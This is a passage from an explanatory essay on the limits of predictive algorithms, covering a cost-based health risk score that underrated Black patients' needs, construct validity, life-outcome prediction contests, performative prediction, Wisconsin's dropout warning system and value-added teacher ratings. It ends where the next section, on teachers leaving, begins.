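At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap in long-term blood sugar alone was large enough to imply a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

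To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real programme could not have made these swaps, because they relied on health records from the year the score was meant to predict.

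### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Write *R* for the score, *C* for the next year's cost and *H* for the number of chronic conditions in that year. The notation E[*C* | *R* = *r*, Black] means the average cost of Black patients whose score is *r*. A score is equally accurate about cost for both groups if, at every value of *r*,

> E[*C* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*C* | *R* = *r*, white].

Black and white patients with the same commercial score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the score against cost, its target variable, would have found almost no sign of racial bias.

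The programme's purpose called for a different equation, with illness in place of cost:

> E[*H* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, white].

The second equation failed, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The first can still hold if the same illness leads to different spending in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients on average. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more conditions but cost only 12 per cent more.

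Suppose each condition leads to $6,000 of spending for a white patient and $4,500 for a Black patient. A perfect predictor of cost predicts $18,000 for both a white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $24,000, a white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs six. Better data or a better formula would not remove this difference, because the cost predictions are already perfect.

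Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that other researchers devised for a child welfare tool. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. Real models fall well short of that, but the test separates the problems that accuracy could solve from the rest.

### The tests of construct validity

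Social scientists have long had methods for checking whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapt these methods to computer systems. They distinguish this property, called validity, from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but wrong. Validity is a matter of degree, and they divide the evidence for it into seven kinds.

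*Face validity* means that the measurements look plausible. A cost score passes this test easily, since people with heart failure do tend to cost more than healthy people. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out that the test can only rule a measure out, because a plausible measure may still be invalid.

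*Content validity* means that the measure captures all of the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach split it into three requirements. First, if people understand the construct in different ways, the developers must state which meaning they intend. Here they did, by equating benefit with need. Second, the measure must use the right inputs. Cost fails this requirement because it reflects access to care as well as health. Third, the formula must match how those inputs relate to the construct. For cost to meet this requirement, a dollar of spending would have to indicate the same amount of need in every patient.

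*Convergent validity* means agreement with other measures of the same construct. The score does fairly well on this test because cost correlates strongly with illness. It would probably agree even better with a rival company's cost score, but that would prove little, because both scores would predict cost in place of illness. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with poorly validated measures can create a false sense of security.

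*Discriminant validity* means that the measure does not pick up some other construct. This score picked up access to care. Jacobs and Wallach cite the finding that only 18 per cent of the patients the score selected were Black. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample, and comparing only these two percentages could suggest that the score favoured them. The fault shows up only when one also looks at how ill the patients were.

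A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts other things that should go with the construct, beyond the target variable itself. Coston and colleagues describe a child welfare score that predicts whether a child will be taken into foster care. Its developers showed that high-scoring children were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries, and argued that removal from home was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. The health score would have passed a similar check on all patients together, because higher scores did go with more illness, but it failed when the researchers looked at Black and white patients separately.

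A closely related test is *hypothesis validity*, which is whether the measurements support well-founded hypotheses about the construct. Black Americans have worse health than white Americans on average, but a researcher who measured need by cost would understate the difference. In this sample, the gap would be 12 per cent by cost, compared with 58 per cent by number of conditions.

*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. Patients who had received too little care in the past had lower costs, so they got lower scores and were less likely to be offered more care. A fairness check that used cost as the correct answer would have missed this, which is one reason Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for judging fairness.

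### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

Guerdan and colleagues divide building a predictor into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how a recorded outcome *Y* will stand for the outcome they want to predict, *Y\**. In the prediction step, they fit a formula that estimates *Y* from the available data. Testing the formula on new cases checks only the prediction step. The measurement step rests on assumptions, because there are no recorded values of *Y\** to compare with *Y*.

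The framework traces how the records came about, and identifies five sources of bias. The examples here apply them to a care programme.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the one wanted | Spending understates the need of patients with poor access to care |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | A nurse's visits keep a patient out of hospital, so the patient looks low-risk |
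| Selective labels | Records show the outcome of only one of the possible decisions | Nobody knows how an enrolled patient would have done without the programme |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics | Doctors enrolled some groups more often, so the records say more about how those groups fare in the programme |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor enrolled a patient who sounded unwell on the telephone |

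Of the five problems, only measurement error can occur when decisions have no effect on the outcome. The other four arise because decisions affect the outcome, and any useful care programme must affect it. Obermeyer and colleagues ruled out, through several checks, a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used, so measurement error is the main explanation for their result.

The pattern of the error matters as well as its size. When the gap between spending and true need depends on race, the errors do not cancel out, and collecting more records of the same kind only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. If the gap were random and unrelated to anything about the patient, the errors would tend to cancel out, and a formula could still learn the right averages.

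Researchers who run experiments on how people work with predictions have mostly ignored these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 such experiments and found that in 66 of them, the researchers treated the recorded outcome as the real goal, gave people and software the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

### A statistical test for the wrong target

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a formal test of discriminant validity, which checks whether a score predicts something it should not. An analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and an unacceptable one, such as race. The procedure converts the score into a separate set of probabilities for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison, and then compares the errors. The score passes only if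 the data give strong evidence that it predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the unacceptable one. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

The paper applies the test to a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91 per cent of students, its error in predicting race was smaller than its error in predicting any of the three acceptable outcomes. A second model, trained to hide information about race, also failed.

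The 91 per cent figure is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. About 93 per cent of the students in the data were white, so a useless model that gave everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white would also be nearly right about most of them, while its guesses about first-year grades would be no better than chance. Another of the paper's results avoids this problem. Given one white and one non-white student at random, the first model ranked the white student higher 89 per cent of the time, but given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it ranked the student with better grades higher only 63 per cent of the time.

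The paper also tests COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It could not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25. The same comparison for race narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.025, with a *p*-value of 0.0255. When models keep failing, the paper advises developers to reconsider what they are predicting before they adjust the model.

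A cost score might well pass this test. It could predict illness better than it predicts race, and still give the same score to a Black patient with four conditions and a white patient with three. The test also needs an acceptable outcome other than cost, so somebody would already have to suspect that cost was the wrong target.

### The case for explicit targets

Defenders of algorithms can point out that researchers quickly found a remedy once they had identified the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors, all without using race and differing only in the label. They then examined the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores under each.

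| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group. This group accounted for less of the total spending than the group chosen by predicted cost, but for almost as much of the spending on emergencies and hospital stays, which the programme might be able to prevent.

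The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The new label cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent, without any new statistical technique.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. They made many of the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who joined the programme were Black. In simulations, picking patients at random from those with the same scores produced 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the most predicted conditions at each score produced 26.9 per cent. The simulations could not include everything that affected enrolment, such as administrative rules, but they provide no evidence that doctors' judgement made up for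 the faulty target.

In the newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019), who co-wrote the risk score study, compares it with a hiring experiment from 15 years earlier that used similar résumés under names such as Jamal and Brendan. The experiment found discrimination on average but could not show that any particular firm was at fault. Mullainathan adds that training people to overcome unconscious bias has had modest effects at best. By contrast, the risk score researchers had already built a prototype of a corrected algorithm, and many health systems accepted their offer of free help.

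The general argument is that software requires its makers to be specific. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that this lets people examine a decision in ways that human judgement rarely allows. An investigator can change one input or label and rerun the calculation, but cannot do the same with a doctor. A related paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan adds that an algorithm makes trade-offs between values explicit. The manufacturer's new label, for instance, has to give definite weights to health and cost, and people can dispute those weights.

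This argument depends on auditors having access to the algorithm and knowing what to look for. Most commercial algorithms are secret, and Kleinberg and colleagues make their claim conditional on changes to law and regulation. Access alone is not enough. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated this tool, but it checked how accurately the tool predicted cost, which was not where the fault lay. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had separate data on health. Auditors who know what to look for seem to find many problems. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study and the audits that followed it, reports bias "almost everywhere we looked", including in the prediction of disease and in operational decisions.

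### What a count of conditions leaves out

The new label, like the old one, depends on access to care. A chronic condition is counted only after a doctor has diagnosed and recorded it, and people who have trouble getting care have fewer chances of a diagnosis. Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8. Guerdan and colleagues list medical records, with stroke as the example, among the flawed proxies that earlier research had documented.

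The 84 per cent improvement has the same limitation, because the manufacturer measured it using recorded health conditions. Undiagnosed diabetes is missing from both the label and the data used to test it. Blood tests offer a partial check, but only for patients who have had them.

A count also ignores severity. It adds one for mild high blood pressure and one for heart failure, although the two don't create equal need. In Obermeyer and colleagues' cost figures, Black patients cost $1,801 less than white patients with the same number of conditions, but $1,144 less than white patients with the same particular conditions. More than a third of the first gap therefore came from differences in which illnesses the patients had, so patients with equal counts were not equally ill in any simple sense. Weighting each condition by its severity would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights,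 and using treatment costs would bring back part of the original problem.

Neither avoidable cost nor the count of conditions measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. A patient with six conditions that doctors already manage well may gain less from a nurse's attention than a patient with two that are out of control. Avoidable cost is a serious alternative to the count of conditions because the programme works mainly by preventing emergencies, but spending on emergencies still depends on who goes to hospital. Switching from avoidable cost to the count of conditions raises the Black share of the highest-risk group from 21.0 to 26.7 per cent. To find out which group would gain more, a health system would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning some places at random.

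## A contest to predict how children's lives turn out

The health risk score accurately predicted the next year's costs, but costs were the wrong target. For many other outcomes, the predictions themselves are poor. The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict six outcomes in the lives of American teenagers and their families, was one of the most thorough tests of the predictability condition. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported that nobody predicted any of the six very accurately, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

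The contest used a study that has followed thousands of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000, many of them with unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. In some rounds they also questioned teachers and the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. Social scientists chose the questions because they expected the answers to matter to a child's future. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

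The six outcomes came from the next round of interviews, when the children were 15:

- the child's average school grade, on a scale from 1 to 4
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as hunger or trouble paying bills
- whether the household had suffered an eviction
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job in a layoff
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

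The study team had collected these answers but not yet released them. The organisers gave contestants the outcomes for half of the families to learn from and withheld the rest for testing. When there are thousands of variables, a formula can fit past cases very closely by matching coincidences that will not recur, so it has to be judged on new cases. Applications came from 457 researchers, many of whom worked in groups, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

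### Scoring predictions on new cases

The organisers reported each team's accuracy as R², which compares its squared misses with those of someone who ignores the records and guesses the average of the training cases for everyone:

> R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses of the predictions) ÷ (sum of squared misses of the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. A formula can do worse than that on new cases and score below 0. Suppose the average grade in the training data is 3.0, and a formula predicts the grades of four new pupils.

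| Pupil | Actual grade | Predicted grade | Squared miss of the average | Squared miss of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.90 | 1.00 | 0.8100 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.95 | 0.25 | 0.2025 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.05 | 0.25 | 0.2025 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 0.8100 |
| Total | | | 2.50 | 2.0250 |

R² is 1 − 2.025/2.5, or 0.19, which is also the best score any team achieved for grades. In this example the formula puts all four pupils in the right order, but each guess is only a tenth of the way from the average to the true value. A real formula with the same score makes guesses further from the average, some of them in the wrong direction.

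The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and between 0.03 and 0.06 for grit, eviction, job training and layoffs. Salganik and colleagues compared the winners with a simple formula that used only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The winners did only slightly better than this formula, and many of the other teams did worse than it.

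The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two submissions that differed most were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and combining submissions improved the predictions little. All the teams tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low, and those that suffered an eviction or a layoff.

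These scores do not refute the more than 750 articles that researchers had published from the same data. A study can correctly find that one group of children gets better grades than another on average, even if grades vary so much within each group that knowing a child's group barely helps predict that child's grades.

### Why such rich records predicted so little

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the formulas had missed. They deliberately included many families of children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best formula had predicted. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grade.

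With *X* for a child's recorded history, *Y* for the grade and *f*(*X*) for the prediction, the expected squared error has the same two parts as it did for flat prices:

> E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

Lundberg and colleagues call the variation in outcomes among children with identical records *irreducible error*, and the prediction's distance from those children's average outcome *learning error*. Suppose two children have identical records and earn grades of 2.0 and 4.0. The best single prediction for both is 3.0, which gives an average squared error of 1, all of it irreducible. If a formula predicts 2.5, the average squared error is 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

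Some irreducible error came from events after the last record. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with two working parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Chance also caused error in more trivial ways. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The survey happened to record his grades for that term, and he reported an average of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working there.

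Other causes existed before the children were nine but were missing from the data or recorded only coarsely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola's grades (3.75) were well above the prediction (3.04). Hennessey's difficult relationship with her mother was recorded, but the lowest available answer was "not very close". Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, well below the prediction of 2.71.

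Learning error was probably large too, because the contestants had few cases for so many variables. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, the number of possible combinations of answers would far exceed the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the contestants would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 families.

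| Source of error | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the last record | Bella's father dies | Predicting over a shorter period |
| Causes that nobody recorded | Lola's neighbour | New questions, with enough cases to learn from the answers |
| Causes recorded too coarsely | Hennessey's relationship with her mother | More detailed questions |
| Too few cases for the number of variables | 2,121 families and 12,942 variables | More cases, better models or expert knowledge |

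Better models and more cases therefore reduce only learning error. More variables can reduce irreducible error, but they also make learning harder. The interviews did not produce any short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

The interviews cannot show how much of the total error belongs in each row. People can usually find a story to explain a surprising outcome afterwards, and other children may have lost a father without their grades falling. Sara McLanahan, one of the contest's organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

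### Where prediction has improved since

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) applied one automated procedure to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, they report a median R² of 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

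A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's measured height and 0.53 for household income. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, complicated models improved R² over a single-variable formula by a median of only 0.06. For height, a formula with two variables, the child's sex and height ranking at age nine, matched the best model.

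A Dutch contest tested whether having data on far more people would improve predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used records up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One version of the task used a survey, with 987 people to learn from, and the other used government registers, with about four million.

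The organisers scored each entry by F1, which is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). Here *p* is the share of people selected by the entry's formula who had a child, and *r* is the share the formula selected from all the people who had a child.

| Data | Selected people who had a child | People with a new child whom the formula selected | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |

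Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises its F1, but the survey formula also had the smaller error when the organisers tested both on the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey data included whether people intended to have a child. A formula based on that answer alone scored 0.64. The registers had four million cases but no record of this intention, and training on more than about 100,000 cases brought only marginal gains.

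Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and left only conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. In the simulation, the highest possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. Because 0.76 is below this range, better data or methods might still help. But the simulation assumed that nobody changed their mind or split up with a partner, so the real maximum is probably lower.

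Language models have improved predictions on some tasks, but not in the Dutch contest, where a fine-tuned language model and a similar network trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57 on the registers, just below the winning set of decision trees. That contest closed in October 2024, however, and models have improved greatly since. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on written life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given a history up to some point, it correctly predicted both the next recorded event and the person's age at the time in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best conventional method.

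Most of that gain came from better predictions of when events would happen. The language model predicted the right kind of event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best conventional method. The task is also easier in one respect than predicting a child's grades six years ahead, because some events nearly always follow others, as the end of military service follows its start.

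A new kind of record can also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* bases the result in its title on essays by people born in Britain in 1958, which gave the models information that standard surveys lack. Cantrell and colleagues used only established methods, and consider it an open question how well the newest methods would do on the Fragile Families data.

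### When a weak formula beats a person

A model's low accuracy is not enough reason to prefer human judgement, which may be even less accurate. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a statistical formula, for outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and return to crime. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. One likely reason is that people are less consistent than a formula, which always gives the same answer to the same facts.

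This advantage depends on people being able to record the outcome and agree on it, and on new cases resembling the ones the formula learned from. It also depends on the human forecaster not knowing a decisive fact that the formula omits. Meehl's example was someone whose habits suggest a trip to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken a leg. Similarly, a teacher who knew that Bella's father had died could have improved on a formula whose records stopped at age nine. Teachers and social workers were not asked to compete in the Fragile Families Challenge, so its low scores do not show that they would have done better.

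Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and others that deciding bail with a formula instead of judges could reduce detention before trial by 40 per cent with no increase in crime. Researchers making such an estimate have to infer how detained defendants would have behaved if judges had released them.

A low R² can also hide a useful ranking, particularly for rare events. In the contest's training data, 6 per cent of households suffered an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on how to score yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will face eviction, and a formula picks out a group of 100 that includes 20 of them. If it assigns each group its true rate, R² is only about 0.04. That can be good enough for offering help, since a housing charity that helped those 100 families would reach 20 of the 60 that needed it, compared with about 6 if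 it chose 100 families at random. It can also be far too weak for refusing a home, since a landlord who turned away the same 100 families would reject 80 that were not going to face eviction.

### The case against deciding people's futures by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) oppose most decisions of this kind, however accurate the formula is. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about them based on the predictions. A college practises it when it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not when it sets a minimum exam mark. They examine eight uses in detail, including COMPAS, and argue that the same seven objections apply to all of them.

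The objections arise together in the paper's example of an imaginary state. The state abolishes the minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers predict speeding violations instead, which is the wrong target. Their data include nobody under 16, although younger teenagers can now apply. Accidents are hard to predict in any case. Wealth and neighbourhood are strong predictors, so the system puts poorer families at a disadvantage, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who are refused a licence cannot appeal effectively, because nobody can explain the decision to them, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money automation saved. Those who receive a licence believe they are safe drivers and take more risks.

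Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. At present, they argue, the public has to prove that a system is harmful, when the burden of proof should fall on developers.

Defenders reply that the alternatives have faults too. Wang and colleagues discuss an argument by Johnson and Zhang that the rules agencies write by hand are often crude and untested. An agency might help every household with at least a certain number of members and an income below a certain level, and interest groups may get their favoured categories added to the list of who qualifies. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, though they admit that this is slow and expensive. They also point out that on many tasks a well-designed formula that people can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. This fits Meehl's findings,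 and it is an argument against complicated models but not against simple formulas.

Several of the seven objections also apply to human decision-makers. Judges and caseworkers can rely on misleading signs and treat groups differently, and they too cannot foresee events such as a death in the family. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased. These shared objections count against a formula only where it does worse than the people or rules it would replace, or where its mistakes are harder to challenge.

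Researchers also disagree about how often a decision requires only a prediction. Kleinberg and others give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecast of rain is enough, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. They argue that many policy decisions are similar. Wang and colleagues found no such case among the applications they studied. A court or a school also needs to know what effect its action will have, and it cannot learn this from an accurate forecast of what would happen otherwise.

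### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction about a person can affect what happens to that person. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named this *performative prediction* in a 2020 paper. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that they also defined *performative stability*, the state in which a prediction matches the outcomes that result from acting on it.

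Suppose 40 per cent of a group of pupils would drop out without help. The school gives more help when the predicted risk is higher, so a predicted dropout rate of *p* leads to an actual rate of 0.4 − 0.5*p*. Each year, the school uses the last group's dropout rate as the prediction for a new, similar group.

| Year | Predicted dropout rate | Actual dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
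| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% |

The two columns converge on 26.7 per cent, the stable point. By then the prediction is accurate, but more pupils drop out than in the first year, when the prediction was twice the actual rate and prompted the most help. Anyone who judged the system by its accuracy would rate the first year worst, although the fewest pupils dropped out that year.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a school predicted a dropout rate and its teachers then gave up on pupils so much that exactly that share dropped out, any rate it predicted would look accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass demanding tests of this kind of accuracy and still have the largest possible average error on the outcomes it helps to produce. This would happen if the school predicted 50 per cent, because exactly half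 the pupils would drop out but the school would not know in advance which half. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention whose effects have to be studied like those of any other.

### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin used predictions of this kind in its public schools from 2012 to 2023. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades six to nine to estimate the risk of not graduating. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) reports that the system covered more than 225,000 pupils. The state hoped to raise graduation rates among underserved pupils and reduce wide racial gaps in achievement. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the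 scores and did not systematically record what they did.

Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly ten years of data. They found that it ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no benefit. They also argued that the state could have targeted help just as efficiently using only pupils' schools and districts, because the risk of dropping out depended heavily on where pupils went to school.

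*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems in schools can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Whether an agency should pay for better predictions depends partly on how many people it can help. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) finds that expanding the capacity to screen people brings a larger gain than improving the prediction formula, unless the formula explains either none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. A district with no way of ranking its pupils may therefore gain a lot from a crude formula, but once it has a reasonable one, it would usually do better to reach more pupils.

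## Scoring teachers by their pupils' test results

Many US states have judged teachers using the same kind of school records that Wisconsin used to predict which pupils would drop out. In the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 states with new evaluation systems included pupils' progress on tests in teachers' ratings, according to a count cited in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021). Some used *value-added models*, which estimate how each pupil would have scored with an average teacher and attribute the difference between that estimate and the pupil's actual score to the teacher.

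The attribution condition requires that this difference comes from the teacher. It holds fairly well for averages over many teachers and much less well for one teacher in one year. The quantity condition also matters, because the method adds and subtracts test scores as if every point stood for the same amount of learning, which nobody has established.

### Predicted and actual scores

The basic model is

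> *Y* = *αY*₀ + *βX* + *u* + *e*

where *Y* is a pupil's score this year, *Y*₀ is the same pupil's score last year, and *X* stands for background facts such as family income and first language. The teacher's effect, *u*, is the same for everyone in the class, and *e* covers everything else that affected the pupil's result. Analysts estimate *α* and *β* from all the pupils in a district or state.

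Suppose the best prediction of a pupil's score this year is 16 points plus 0.8 times last year's score, minus 3 points if the family has a low income. One teacher has five pupils.

| Pupil | Last year | Low income | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | no | 56 | 60 | +4 |
| B | 60 | yes | 61 | 59 | −2 |
| C | 70 | no | 72 | 77 | +5 |
| D | 80 | yes | 77 | 75 | −2 |
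| E | 90 | no | 88 | 93 | +5 |

The differences average +2, so the teacher's value-added is 2 points. If pupil E had taken the test with a fever and scored 78, the average would have been −1, and a good teacher would have looked like a poor one. In a class of 20, the same fever would have lowered the average by only 0.75 points. To allow for such accidents, analysts often "shrink" each teacher's average towards zero, by more when the teacher has fewer pupils.

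### Teachers who seem to make pupils taller

Bitler and colleagues tested value-added models on pupils' height, which teachers cannot affect. New York City's schools measure height every year as part of a fitness check, so the researchers could substitute it for test scores in the usual models. They had records of more than 360,000 pupils in grades four and five between 2007 and 2010.

The simpler models, which are the most common in practice, showed large differences between teachers. Moving a fourth-grader from an average teacher to one who was one standard deviation better at "raising height" appeared to add about two-thirds of an inch. The table gives the spread of teacher effects on each outcome, in standard deviations of that outcome among pupils.

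| Model | Grade | Height | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores classroom shocks | 4 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Ignores classroom shocks | 5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Separates out classroom shocks | 4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Separates out classroom shocks | 5 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The researchers found little sign that schools assign taller or faster-growing children to particular teachers, which could have explained the apparent effects of teachers on height. More than 60 per cent of schools appeared to group pupils into classes by their earlier mathematics scores, but only about 10 per cent by height. Teachers who appeared to raise height one year did not tend to do so the next, whereas for mathematics the correlation between a teacher's results in successive years was about 0.5.

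Chance differences between small groups of children explained part of the effect. When the researchers shuffled pupils among teachers at random 499 times, teachers still seemed to affect height, but the spread of these apparent effects was only about 0.05. The rest seems to have come from *classroom shocks*, which affect a whole class in one year and do not follow the teacher into the next. The usual example is a dog barking outside on the day of a test. For height, an error in measuring one class would have the same effect.

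A model can separate these shocks from a teacher's lasting effect only if it has several years of results for the same teacher. Suppose the lasting differences between teachers and the classroom shocks each have a variance of 1, and the differences between individual pupils have a variance of 20, which becomes 1 when averaged over a class of 20. If a class scores 3 points above its prediction, the correct shrinkage factor is the lasting part of the variance divided by the total, or 1/(1 + 1 + 1), so the model should credit the teacher with 1 point. A model with only one year of data can't separate the shock from the teacher's lasting effect, so it uses (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) and credits the teacher with 2 points.

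*Can a teacher really impact student height*, the researchers' summary for Brookings, disputes the reading that their study proved all value-added models worthless. The multi-year models common in research gave the right answer for height and still found differences between teachers in mathematics and English. But school districts often want a score for the latest year, because some teachers have no earlier results and because bonuses are meant to reward recent effort. A multi-year model can identify teachers who are persistently very good or very bad, but it responds slowly when a teacher improves.

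### What happens when a teacher leaves

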